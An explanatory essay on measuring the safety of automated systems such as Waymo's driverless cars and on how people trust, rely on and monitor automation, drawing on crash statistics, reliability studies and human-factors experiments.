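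Measuring a death rate takes longer still. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet as deadly as human drivers would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, with about 96 deaths, to measure its rate to within 20%. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) compares several such estimates, including RAND's figure of 5 billion miles to prove a 20% improvement, and objects that they all rely on the bell curve, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. This has little effect on the RAND figure, since a fleet that was 20% safer would have about 43 deaths in 5 billion miles, enough for the approximation to work. But it matters for much safer cars. For a fleet that was 80% safer, the same formula gives only 78 million miles, which cannot be right because even a fleet with no deaths would need 275 million.

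### When the limit is one failure in a billion

Absolute baselines can be far stricter. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli considered, in the early 1990s, systems whose probability of failing during a ten-hour mission must be no more than one in a billion. Such a system would run for an average of ten billion hours before failing, so waiting for one failure would take over a million years with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

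Engineers had hoped to avoid the wait by using reliability growth models. They test a program until it fails, fix the bug, repeat, and extrapolate the trend. Butler and Finelli tried this on a program from an earlier experiment. Its probability of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to less than 0.1% after the sixth, but the required level was about three in a million billion. According to the trend, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach that level, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years, because testing reveals bugs more slowly as the program fails less often.

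Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, also concluded that only fairly modest levels of reliability can have scientific support. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, agreed that quantifying reliability won't always be practical, but argued that engineers who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk, and that quantification is possible in at least one meaningful case. This last point seems compatible with Butler and Finelli, who allow that very slow systems, unlike a flight computer that takes ten inputs a second, can be an exception if engineers can test them much faster than they run.

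Human driving is a much easier target. At 25 mph, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles is about one death every 3.7 million hours, nearly three thousand times Butler and Finelli's limit. A large fleet can drive that many hours in weeks, so a robotaxi company can hope to show from experience that its cars are safer than people. The maker of a flight computer has to argue from the design, because it cannot gather enough experience to show that the computer meets its limit.

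### Waymo's 271 million miles

The largest comparison of this kind is Waymo's own. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares the cars' crashes, whoever was at fault, with those of human drivers in the same areas.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human baseline | Difference |
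|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

Waymo's researchers built the baseline from police crash reports and state estimates of miles driven. They kept only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road that its cars used, leaving out freeways. They gave more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo's cars drive most, because crash rates are usually higher in dense districts. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, a peer-reviewed study by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, had used much the same method for the first 56.7 million miles.

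People don't report all their crashes, whereas Waymo must report even trivial ones to the federal government. The researchers therefore raised the human rate for injury crashes, assuming that 32% of them are never reported to police. This adjustment is the least certain part of the baseline, but without it Waymo's injury-crash rate would still be about 74% lower than the human rate. The baselines for airbag deployments and serious injuries aren't adjusted this way, which if anything makes human drivers look safer than they are.

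The choice of baseline strongly affects the results for individual cities. Waymo's cars had slightly more injury crashes per mile in San Francisco than in Phoenix, yet the reported reduction was 90% in San Francisco and 71% in Phoenix, because the human crash rate was more than three times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, made its own comparison of Waymo's cars with human drivers, using federal crash reports for 2021 to 2024. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the researchers discarded duplicates and incidents too minor for an ordinary person to report, and separated driverless crashes from those with a monitor on board. Of the 89 Waymo crashes that remained, 64 involved driverless cars, which had driven about 50 million miles. Jacobs, in *Waymo robotaxis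 crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, gives the resulting rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people.

The IIHS study found 81% fewer injury crashes, very close to Waymo's own figure. This agreement is probably the best reason to trust the overall result, although the mileage still comes from Waymo, the only company to publish it. The two comparisons agree less well on individual cities. For all reportable crashes, IIHS found a 35% reduction in San Francisco and 76% in Phoenix. Some of the disagreement arises because IIHS counted milder crashes over an earlier period, and Waymo's weighting towards busy districts may explain some of the rest.

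### What the comparison leaves out

Critics mainly object to using the average human driver as the benchmark. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports the objection that comparing new cars full of expensive sensors with a human fleet that includes old cars and distracted drivers mostly shows the value of automatic emergency braking. Waymo has a fairly good answer about the old cars. In an insurance study covering 25 million miles, its cars had 92% fewer injury claims than the whole human fleet and 90% fewer than people driving recent models. The insurer Swiss Re did the study with Waymo, so it isn't independent. Comparing Waymo with recent models also doesn't address the objection about drunk and distracted drivers, because they drive new cars too.

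Part of the difference in injuries may also come from where the cars drive rather than how well they drive. Jacobs notes that half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened on streets with limits under 25 mph, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes, and slow crashes injure fewer people.

Infobae also reports that Phil Koopman, a specialist in autonomous vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that dashboards of totals can serve as public relations and play down unusual failures. A crash on US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge, described in Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*, illustrates his point. In October 2025, a Waymo car entered the freeway by mistake and stopped in a lane. Two minutes later, a driver steering around it hit a pickup truck, which went through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Waymo's comparison excludes freeways and covers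 only crashes in which another vehicle, person or object touches the Waymo, so this crash would apparently be excluded on both grounds.

The contact rule applies equally to human drivers, so it is fair unless driverless cars cause other people to crash more often than human drivers do, for instance by stopping in odd places. There is some reason to wonder whether they do. Understanding AI reviewed 78 serious crashes that Waymo reported between August 2025 and March 2026 and found that other drivers had caused most of them, with 48 hitting the Waymo from behind. When the Waymo was at fault, it had nearly always been too cautious. The review relied on Waymo's descriptions of the crashes, but it fits the company's figures, in which rear-end injury crashes fell less (48%) than injury crashes at intersections (96%).

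Waymo's cars have driven enough miles on city streets to assess their rates of injury crashes and airbag deployments. Serious-injury crashes are rarer, and the published percentages imply that Waymo had only about three, where human drivers would have had 58. With so few crashes, the true average could be nearly nine, which would still be 85% below the human baseline. The exact figure of 95% is therefore uncertain, but we can safely conclude that Waymo's cars have far fewer serious crashes on these streets.

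The evidence for individual cities varies. Waymo reports a 100% reduction in serious crashes in Atlanta, where it had driven 8.6 million miles without one. By the 3/n rule, that only shows a rate below about 0.35 per million miles. The human rate there is 0.22, so the data can't yet show whether Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers. In Los Angeles, 67 million miles without a serious crash put the rate below 0.045, which is convincing evidence of an improvement on the human rate of 0.15.

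The comparison doesn't settle whether Waymo's cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have caused about three deaths in 271 million miles, so zero, one or two deaths among Waymo's crashes would prove little. Waymo acknowledges that it hasn't driven far enough to test for a difference in fatalities, and it counts them among serious crashes rather than reporting them separately. Cars that seldom injure anyone badly probably seldom kill, but this is inferred from injuries rather than measured directly. The comparison also provides no evidence about freeways, where California's regulators intervened in November. It pools every version of the software since the service began, so a recent update could have made the cars less safe without changing the totals much.

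### How safe the public wants machines to be

People generally want automated vehicles to be safer than the average driver. When the Law Commissions, which advise on legal reform in Britain, consulted on the question, every respondent agreed with this, but they disagreed on how much safer the vehicles should be. In a later government consultation, 56% supported the careful and competent standard and 39% opposed it. Some opponents wanted a higher standard, but others doubted that the cars could meet this one. People who answer consultations are not a representative sample of the public.

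The Department for Transport also held six workshops with members of the public. Participants moderately supported the careful and competent standard, and their support increased once they understood that it was higher than the average driver's. Some proposed the advanced driving exam as a benchmark, and others liked the idea. A survey by DG Cities, which the department cites, found that safety was not a priority for many respondents, but that making the cars safer than careful drivers could raise public support significantly. On this evidence, the public clearly wants the cars to perform better than the average driver, but it is much less certain that people insist on better performance than a careful driver's.

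Supporters of a higher standard argue that careful driving is an unambitious goal for a machine that never tires and can see in every direction. Requiring a wide safety margin over human drivers also helps when a regulator can't measure safety precisely, because the regulator is then less likely to approve a car that seems slightly safer than people but is really more dangerous.

Opponents reply that nobody has defined a standard above "careful and competent" that a regulator could measure. British industry also warned the department that a higher standard would conflict with the draft United Nations rules, which also use the careful and competent driver. The broader objection is that more people would die while waiting for safer autonomous cars. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* adds that the cars would improve faster in widespread use because they would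 drive more miles.

The argument against waiting is strong if early deployment doesn't delay the better cars that come later. Suppose automated cars took over a tenth of American driving, which at the 2013 rate accounts for about 3,270 deaths a year. Cars that were 10% safer than people would save about 330 lives a year, and cars that were 90% safer would save about 2,940. If crashes by the early cars turned the public against the technology and delayed the better ones by a year, the lives lost would cancel out about eight years of lives saved by the early cars. If early deployment instead brought the better cars forward by a year, it would save about 2,600 more lives. The early cars would also have to be safer than the drivers they replace. A robotaxi often replaces a taxi or ride-hailing driver, and Waymo says no public data is good enough to compare its cars with those drivers.

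## How people respond when a system does better or worse than expected

People judge a machine partly by what they expected of it, so early crashes could turn the public against automated cars even if human drivers crash more often. People who work with automated systems respond in a similar way. Their expectations may come from an advertisement, a training course or a colleague's complaints. If the system does better or worse than they expected, their trust in it changes, and they may then use it more or less.

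This process can go wrong at any step. A doctor who never learns which patients later fell ill can't tell how well the diagnostic software did. *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (Vu, Haase and colleagues, 2025) reviews 52 papers on how people work with automation and describes an *expectation mismatch*, in which people who only partly understand a system expect too much of it. They are unprepared when it fails, and tend to blame the technology without recognising their own responsibility.

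People's trust in a system, or their belief that it will do its job, also doesn't always determine whether they rely on it. A tired driver may leave the automatic steering on without trusting it, and a clerk may trust software completely but still check its work because their employer insists.

In 1997, Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley named two ways reliance goes wrong. *Misuse* means relying on a system too much, such as letting a car steer itself where it can't detect the lane markings. *Disuse* means neglecting a system that would help, such as switching off a useful alarm after a few false alerts. Whether someone relies on a system too much or too little depends on how well they would do without it. Forecasting software that is wrong 30% of the time is still worth using if the person would be wrong 40% of the time.

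### Seeing a machine make mistakes

The best-known experiments on disuse are the five forecasting experiments in *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), which had nearly 2,400 participants. In three, participants read the application details of real business students and predicted how well each had done compared with their classmates. In the other two, they ranked American states by number of airline passengers. A statistical model made the same forecasts from the same information. Participants then chose whether the model's forecasts or a person's (usually their own) would decide their bonus.

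Before choosing, some participants saw the results of 10 or 15 practice forecasts by the model, some saw a person's, some saw both and some saw neither. The model was better in every experiment, with people's errors 15–29% larger than the model's for the students and 90–97% larger for the states. Yet in all four experiments that tested the effect of seeing the model's results, people who had seen them were less likely to choose it. This was true even of people who had watched the model beat the person, although in one experiment that difference could have been chance. Seeing a person's mistakes did not make participants significantly less likely to choose the person.

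In the first experiment, participants who had seen no results expected the model to come within five percentiles of the right answer 47% of the time, and expected their own forecasts to be that close 37% of the time. Judging by the bonuses each would have earned, the actual figures were about 18% for the model and 14% for the participants. It was reasonable to think less of the model after seeing its results, but not to switch to a less accurate forecaster.

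Lower trust doesn't fully explain the switch. Participants who had seen the model's results were, on average, about equally confident in the model and the person, but most still bet on the person. In Dietvorst and colleagues' largest experiment, some participants thought the model was more likely than they were to get a state exactly right. Of these, 63% chose the model if they had not seen its results, and 55% if they had.

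People who expect a system to be nearly perfect may lose the most trust when it makes a mistake. Vu and colleagues report that people are especially likely to blame technology when their expectations are unrealistic. Expectations were high in the forecasting experiments, where participants who had seen no results thought the model would place 30 of the 50 states exactly, when it actually placed six. But the researchers did not test whether the people with the highest expectations lost the most trust. In one experiment, people who had seen the model's results said it had done about as well as they expected. They may have misremembered their expectations, or disappointment may be only part of the reason people abandon a model.

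Dietvorst and colleagues ran their largest experiment, with 1,036 people, as a direct replication because some of their earlier studies had given weaker results. The replication makes chance an unlikely explanation, but the participants in all five experiments were students and online workers playing for small sums. They were also more willing to bet on the model against somebody else than against themselves, so professionals whose jobs are at risk might resist more strongly. But the model's errors were at best about half the size of a person's, and Dietvorst and colleagues don't know whether people would also abandon a machine that was many times more accurate. Waymo claims an advantage that large for its cars in avoiding serious crashes.

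### Letting people change the answer

The same team later reduced disuse by letting people make small adjustments to a model's forecasts. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) asked people to forecast school students' test scores and told them that a model's forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Among participants who had to use the model's forecasts unchanged or not at all, 32% chose the model, compared with 76% of those who could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles.

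A second experiment, with 816 people, varied how much participants could change the model's forecasts. The share who chose to use the model was 47% when they could not change its forecasts, 71% when they could change them by up to 5 or 10 percentiles, and 68% when the limit was 2. Participants who could make changes also forecast more accurately, because more of them used the model. In a third experiment, people who had adjusted the forecasts were more satisfied and more likely to use the model again, even after learning how large their errors had been.

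Letting people make small changes to a forecast is useful to an organisation whose staff refuse to use good software. But a person who can move a forecast by only two percentiles has almost no influence on the result. They are in the loop mainly so that they will accept the machine, and their presence is not evidence that anyone is catching its mistakes.

Correcting a machine can also lower trust in it. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters*, showed people a simulated system that located objects in photographs. Some participants only marked each answer right or wrong, while others also redrew the boxes around the objects. Those who redrew the boxes trusted the system less and thought it less accurate, though its accuracy was the same for everyone. In two further experiments, editing the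 list of words that a system used to identify a text's topic had no such effect.

Honeycutt and colleagues attribute the difference to the task. A box's position is clearly right or wrong, so correcting it draws attention to a mistake, while the choice of words is partly a matter of opinion. This may also explain why Dietvorst's participants liked adjusting forecasts. They didn't know the right answer when they made a change, so it felt like exercising control rather than fixing a mistake. People whose job is to fix a machine's obvious errors could therefore underestimate the machine, especially if they rarely see its successes.

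### How a run of success leads to a crash

When a machine does better than expected, people tend to check it less, and this is often sensible. If q is the chance of a failure, L the loss that a check would prevent and c the cost of checking, it is worth checking as long as

q × L > c.

Suppose a check takes one minute and an unnoticed mistake wastes four hours. Checking is worthwhile if the machine fails more often than once in 240 jobs. After a long run of good work, a person may reasonably estimate that the machine fails less often than that and stop checking. But that estimate may not hold if the next job differs from the earlier ones in a way the person hasn't noticed.

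*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018) reports a test-track study of 106 drivers who supervised a highly reliable automated car for 30 minutes. Then the vehicle in front moved out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag, and the driver had to intervene to avoid hitting it. Reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, and some drivers had received explicit instructions about the system's limits and their duty to supervise it. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers (28%) crashed while looking straight at the object. A Volvo Cars presentation, *How do we know the driver is in the loop* (Ljung Aust, 2020), gives the same count.

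Because the study had so few drivers, the true rate could be anywhere from about 19% to 39%, but even the lower figure would be alarming. The researchers conclude that drivers must understand that they need to act, not just look at the danger. Some drivers apparently took half an hour of smooth driving behind another vehicle as good evidence that the car would stop for a stationary object, when it mainly showed that the car could follow a vehicle.

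A later simulator experiment also suggests that automation affects acting more than looking. In *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, drivers supervised a system that steered and controlled the speed. They began their first relevant manoeuvre significantly later than when they drove manually, which left less time before a collision. The researchers found only one effect on when drivers first looked at a hazard, which they suspect was due to chance.

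Drivers' behaviour earlier in a drive may help predict whether they will crash. *Out-of-the-loop crash prediction* (2019) used data from 54 of the test-track drivers to develop a prediction algorithm, and linked three patterns of earlier behaviour to whether they crashed. The algorithm may not work on other drivers, but a car that could identify unready drivers would be safer than one that only checks where they are looking.

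When a system performs very well, people left with nothing to do may stop paying attention, or they may start interfering. Vu and colleagues cite a laboratory experiment in which people whose machine greatly outperformed them felt they were contributing too little and intervened more often than they needed to.

### Matching reliance to a known accuracy

Drivers can match their reliance on a system to its accuracy fairly well if they know how accurate it is and have time to think. Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain*, asked 315 people to rate how good or bad various outcomes would be, such as avoiding a collision. The researchers weighted these ratings by the system's accuracy to find the best response to each of its suggestions.

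For example, a driver might score swerving around a real obstacle at +15, swerving for no reason at −3, hitting the obstacle at −15 and correctly ignoring a false warning at 0 (these scores are invented). If a warning is right with probability p, the expected score is 15p − 3(1 − p) for swerving and −15p for ignoring the warning. Swerving is better when p is above 1/11, so the driver should swerve unless more than ten in eleven warnings are false.

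Zhang and colleagues then ran two simulator experiments with 54 participants each. When drivers had more than 3.5 seconds to decide, their choices were close to the best response given the system's accuracy. With less time, they made simple, cautious choices, such as always avoiding a collision, whatever the system suggested. That habit would do little harm with the scores above, but it would do more if swerving put the car in the path of a lorry.

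These drivers did better than many on the test track, perhaps because the system had stated its accuracy and asked them to decide. The test-track drivers had to realise for themselves that they needed to make a decision. The "best response" in the simulator also reflects what people said they valued, so good scores there don't necessarily mean fewer crashes. Still, the results suggest that a sudden handover is a bad time for a driver to work out how much to trust the car.

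### Updates that break good habits

People who use a machine for a long time learn where it goes wrong. This knowledge can make a mediocre machine safe to use, but an update to the machine can make the knowledge useless. Gagan Bansal and colleagues pointed out in 2019 that a more accurate version can therefore make the team of person and machine less accurate.

Suppose software reads 1,000 forms a day, 800 typed and 200 handwritten (all the numbers are invented). The clerk who uses it has learned that it makes mistakes only on handwriting, so they check every handwritten form, correct all the mistakes and don't check the typed ones. The supplier then releases an update.

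| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes on 800 typed forms | 0 | 60 |
| Mistakes on 200 handwritten forms | 100 | 0 |
| Accuracy of the software alone | 90% | 94% |
| Mistakes left after the clerk's checks | 0 | 60 |

The software now makes 40% fewer mistakes, but the number that get past the clerk rises from none to 60 a day. The clerk might eventually discover this, but every form they check is correct, so the new version looks perfect.

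Bansal and colleagues proposed measuring an update's *compatibility*, the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. Here the old version was right on 900 forms and the new one is right on 840 of those, a compatibility of 93%. A supplier could give up some accuracy to raise this figure, or tell users where the new mistakes are. Announcing only that the software has changed may not be enough. In Honeycutt and colleagues' experiment with photographs, some participants believed the system was updating itself in response to their feedback, but this belief had no significant effect on how accurate they thought it was. Those participants had no new version to discover, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about real updates.

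### How much freedom people give coding agents

Some of the largest records of how reliance changes with experience come from the use of AI agents, which are systems that use tools to take actions such as editing files and running commands. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers people who use Claude Code, the company's programming agent. By default, the agent asks for approval before each action, which keeps the person in the loop. Users can instead approve all actions in advance, which puts them on the loop if they keep watching.

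People with fewer than 50 sessions approved all of the agent's actions in advance in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share had risen to more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (single stretches of work by the agent), compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to stepping in when something goes wrong.

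That is plausible, since somebody who approves every action has little need to interrupt. But the increase in interruptions doesn't show that users catch most mistakes, because nobody counted the ones they missed. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* described the increase as small, and more than 90% of experienced users' turns still ran without interruption. Only 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, while 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

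The figures may also exaggerate how much individuals change. People who were disappointed with the agent early on probably stopped using it, so those who reach 750 sessions are likely the ones it suited. Some users may have changed the default just because they found it annoying.

The longest turns also grew steadily, from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat. Anthropic notes that turn length didn't jump when new models came out, and suggests that growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements all contributed. This also fits the idea that people carry their habits from one version to the next, which is convenient but becomes risky when a new model makes different kinds of mistakes from the old one.

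The clearest sign of well-calibrated reliance comes from Anthropic's own staff, who stepped in less as their AI agent improved. Between August and December 2025, the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. However, Claude itself judged which tasks had succeeded.

Knowing the subject seems to matter as well as knowing the tool. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions and found that an instruction from an expert in the task led to about 12 actions, compared with five for a novice. Sessions by people with at least intermediate expertise met the strictest test of success 28–33% of the time, compared with 15% for novices. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it. Experts therefore seem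 to delegate more because they can give better instructions and recognise bad results, rather than because they trust the system blindly. However, Claude assessed both expertise and success from the same transcripts, so a fluent user may have scored well on both.

Programmers can run a program to see whether it works. Anthropic expects the shift toward giving agents more freedom to be slower or different in fields where checking an answer takes as much expertise as producing it. After 750 sessions, a lawyer who gives an agent as much freedom as a programmer does may have seen far less evidence of its mistakes.

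### When a surprise should change the person's role

How far a failure should lower trust depends on how much evidence the original expectation had behind it. Imagine two machines, each with an estimated failure rate of 0.1%. One has failed 10 times in 10,000 trials. The other is new, and its estimate is little more than the maker's assurance, so the buyer gives it only as much weight as 10 trials. In Bayesian statistics, which combines earlier beliefs with new evidence, if r is the first estimate and n is its weight in trials, the estimate after one more trial that ends in failure is

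(nr + 1)/(n + 1).

The well-tested machine's failure rate is 11/10,001, or 0.11%, and the new machine's is 1.01/11, or 9.2%. If the owner lets machines run without a person only when their failure rate is below 1%, the well-tested machine can keep running alone, but the new one needs a person back in the loop.

The formula also shows that it can be reasonable for people to lose trust faster than they gain it. A success would have lowered the estimate for the new machine only from 0.1% to 0.09%. After the failure, it would take about 1,000 successes in a row to bring the estimate back to 0.1%. Dietvorst's participants also began with little evidence, so they were right to revise their opinions sharply. But a worse opinion of the machine justifies changing the person's role only if the person would do better, or would catch enough of the machine's mistakes to be worth keeping.

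A machine's track record is most informative about the conditions in which it was built up. Waymo has a long record on city streets, so when three of its cars drove into the freeway construction closure, people should barely have changed their estimate of how reliable the cars are there. That record gave no similar reassurance about freeways, and three cars making the same mistake suggested a fault that would recur. California's regulators therefore had good reason to ban the driverless cars from freeways while allowing them on other roads.

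Unexpected success justifies giving the person a smaller role only if the machine has faced the difficult cases and somebody would have noticed its failures. After an update, the owner of the well-tested machine might count its 10,000 earlier trials as only 100. A single failure would then raise the estimated failure rate from 0.1% to 1.1%, which is enough to justify bringing the person back.

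## What a human monitor can still catch when failures are rare

An owner who puts a person back beside a machine after a failure expects that person to catch the next one. To do so, the monitor has to notice that something is wrong, understand it, decide what to do and act, all before the harm happens:

time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to act < time available.

Suppose an automated car is travelling at 70 mph when a stopped lorry comes into view 200 metres ahead, and the software doesn't react. Hard braking on a dry road would stop the car in about 70 metres, so the monitor has to start braking within the first 130. The car covers that distance in just over four seconds, so a monitor who takes three seconds to look up has about one second left to recognise the hazard and start braking.

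### How quickly drivers take over

Judging by average take-over times, four seconds is enough for a driver to respond. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) collected 520 average take-over times from 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Take-over time runs from the warning or the hazard to the driver's first action, such as braking, steering or pressing a button. The overall mean was 2.72 seconds.

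Average take-over times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, partly because drivers take longer when they have more time. The slowest group had a 60-second countdown. Within the same study, drivers with a longer time limit took 1.35 seconds more on average than drivers with a shorter one, so a driver who takes over slowly may have been able to do it faster. Other delays are harder to explain as a choice. Holding a device such as a phone added 1.33 seconds, and in a few studies drivers who had their eyes closed beforehand took 1.19 seconds longer than alert drivers.

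Averages also hide the drivers most likely to crash. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, point out that individual drivers could have taken much longer than the means suggest, and that collisions are outliers. Suppose take-over times average 2.7 seconds, with an invented standard deviation of 1.2 seconds and the long tail of slow responses typical of reaction times. About one driver in nine would then start braking too late to avoid the lorry. Some of the others might brake too gently or swerve into another lane, which take-over times don't record.

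Drivers in these experiments also had more help than they would in many real failures. In 486 of the 520 averages, the car warned the driver to take over. A monitor matters most when the software doesn't detect its own failure and so gives no warning, but only 34 averages cover that situation. Most of this research therefore measures how fast people respond to an alarm, with much less evidence about whether they would notice a failure by themselves.

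### Missing the failure

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested whether people notice failures that trigger no alarm. In two experiments, 40 people used a simple flight simulator for four 30-minute sessions. They did a tracking task and managed the fuel by hand, while an automated routine watched for system malfunctions. Participants were supposed to catch the ones it missed. For some participants, the routine caught a constant share of the malfunctions, either high or low, while for others the share alternated between low and high every ten minutes.

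After about 20 minutes, participants with the constant routine were substantially worse at catching the failures it missed. Researchers call this *complacency*, meaning that people check an automated system too little because it seems to be working. Laziness is a poor explanation here, because the participants also had to do two other tasks themselves. When monitoring was the only task, participants caught failures very efficiently, and the routine's reliability made no difference.

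Giving a monitor nothing else to do probably helps, but the experiment can't show that a person would stay alert for months. To measure detection in 30-minute sessions, researchers have to include failures far more often than a good machine produces them. Someone who is attentive in the laboratory might stop paying attention after a year in which nothing went wrong. Before Uber's test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe in 2018, its monitor had looked away from the road.

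A person can also notice a failure but be too slow to understand it. In 1995, Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris automated a navigation task with an expert system, software that applies specialists' rules to recommend decisions. When the system failed, participants who had been relying on it took longer to make decisions themselves. They also had lower *situation awareness*, meaning they had a weaker grasp of what was happening and what was likely to happen next. Endsley and Kiris thought this was most likely because participants had been passively receiving information instead of working through it.

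Psychologists call this the out-of-the-loop performance problem, although it usually affects people who are on the loop. In the lorry example, a monitor with this problem might be looking straight ahead and still need an extra second to realise that the car isn't slowing down.

### More automation, worse recovery

If people lose track because they have too little to do, recovery should get worse as a machine takes over more of a job. In 2014, Linda Onnasch and colleagues pooled 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. Few of the papers reported effect sizes, so the team used rankings instead. For each experiment, they ranked the systems by how much was automated, ranked the results, and measured how closely the two rankings agreed using Kendall's tau, which is +1 when the rankings match, −1 when they are reversed and 0 when they are unrelated.

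With more automation, performance improved while the machine worked (tau = +0.51, from 16 experiments), but got worse when the machine broke down and people had to do the task by hand (−0.34, from nine). Situation awareness also tended to fall (−0.29), though less consistently. Five of 11 experiments found a loss, four found no change and two found an improvement, so a loss of awareness is a reasonable worry but not a certainty. One of the two improvements came from *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), an experiment by Endsley and David Kaber on a task that changed as people worked on it.

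Onnasch and colleagues thought that the greatest danger comes when a system moves from analysing information to choosing the action. In experiments that included this change, the tau for performance after a breakdown was −0.90. Only two of the six experiments seem to have measured such performance, so the figure is weak evidence for a general rule. The idea is still plausible, because a person who chooses the action has to keep up with the situation.

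Hancock (2013), in *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance*, found some evidence that people monitor better when they keep part of the task. Twelve pilots in a flight simulator followed a flight path and watched a set of lights and gauges while also attacking targets on the ground. In one condition, the computer found each target, chose the weapon and fired. In another, it did everything except fire. The pilots responded faster to the lights and gauges when they controlled the firing themselves, even though this gave them more to do. Hancock argues that pilots should keep control over the release of weapons. The result gives good reason to doubt that full automation frees a person's attention, because somebody still has to watch it. It is weaker evidence about who should control weapons, because it measured how quickly pilots responded to lights and gauges,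 and the automated trials lasted only six minutes.

Short laboratory tasks may also be a poor guide to complicated workplaces. Human factors researchers Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such experiments can predict how people will perform in any reasonably complex system, where unanticipated events can emerge. Most of the 18 experiments used students, although the three that used experts showed no clear difference. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, describe earlier findings on partly automated cars as mixed. Some studies found that drivers looked away from the road much more when the automation was on, while others suggested that driving with it was about as demanding as driving by hand. The safest conclusion is that more automation often makes recovery harder, by an amount that varies from job to job.

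### Following the machine into a mistake

A monitor who notices and understands a situation may still make the wrong decision because the machine recommends it. *Automation bias* is the tendency to give an automated system's output more weight than it deserves and to neglect other evidence. It causes errors of omission, when a person does nothing because the machine raised no alarm, and errors of commission, when a person follows bad advice. In one experiment, pilots received a false automated alert to shut down an engine. All of them shut it down, although they insisted in interviews that they would only have reduced its power to idle.

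*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, found complacency and automation bias in experts as well as beginners, and argued that attention plays a central part in both problems. The radiologists who counted the same X-ray evidence twice made a related mistake, but they had time to think. Automation bias is more dangerous when the monitor has only seconds to find a reason to disagree.

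In March and April 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing all three airmen aboard the two planes. A Patriot battery tracks objects by radar, and its software classifies them as aircraft or missiles. The crew can hold fire, but if the screen shows a missile coming toward them, they have very little time to decide, and they may die if they wrongly hold fire. Most of what they know about the object also comes from the radar and software they would have to overrule.

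A human veto achieves little when the crew can't tell false alarms from real ones. Suppose 1,000 friendly aircraft pass a battery for every enemy missile, and the software recognises every missile but mistakes one friendly aircraft in 1,000 for a missile. On average, there will be one false alarm for every real one, even though the software is right about 99.9% of the aircraft. If both alarms look the same on the screen, the crew can only guess which is real. Holding fire every time would let the missiles through, and firing every time would shoot down an average of one friendly aircraft per missile.

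Being more careful wouldn't help the operators here, because it wouldn't give them more information. They would need another source, such as a radio call to the aircraft's commanders, and enough time to use it. Without both, a system like this is still at level 6 on the ten-step scale, but its operators can't tell a friend from an enemy when deciding whether to use their veto.

### A break-even rule

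The rule for checking a machine's work in the previous section assumed that a check always finds the mistake and never causes one. A real monitor misses some failures and sometimes intervenes when the machine was right. A monitor is worth having if

q × s × H > w × h + c,

where q is the failure rate, s the share of failures the monitor catches and H the harm avoided each time. On the other side, w is the rate of wrong interventions, h the harm each one does and c the monitor's cost per job, in the same units as the harm.

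The table compares two machines using illustrative values. The harm avoided is 1, the monitor intervenes wrongly once in 10,000 jobs, causing a harm of 0.5, and staffing costs nothing. The monitor catches fewer of the second machine's failures because they are rarer.

| Per million jobs | 1 failure in 1,000, 60% caught | 1 failure in 100,000, 20% caught |
|---|---|---|
| Harm without a monitor | 1,000 | 10 |
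| Harm the monitor prevents | 600 | 2 |
| Harm from wrong interventions | 50 | 50 |
| Harm with a monitor | 450 | 58 |

The monitor cuts the first machine's harm by more than half, but makes the second machine nearly six times as harmful. This can happen without anyone becoming careless, because the monitor makes the same number of wrong interventions in both cases, while the better machine has very few failures to catch.

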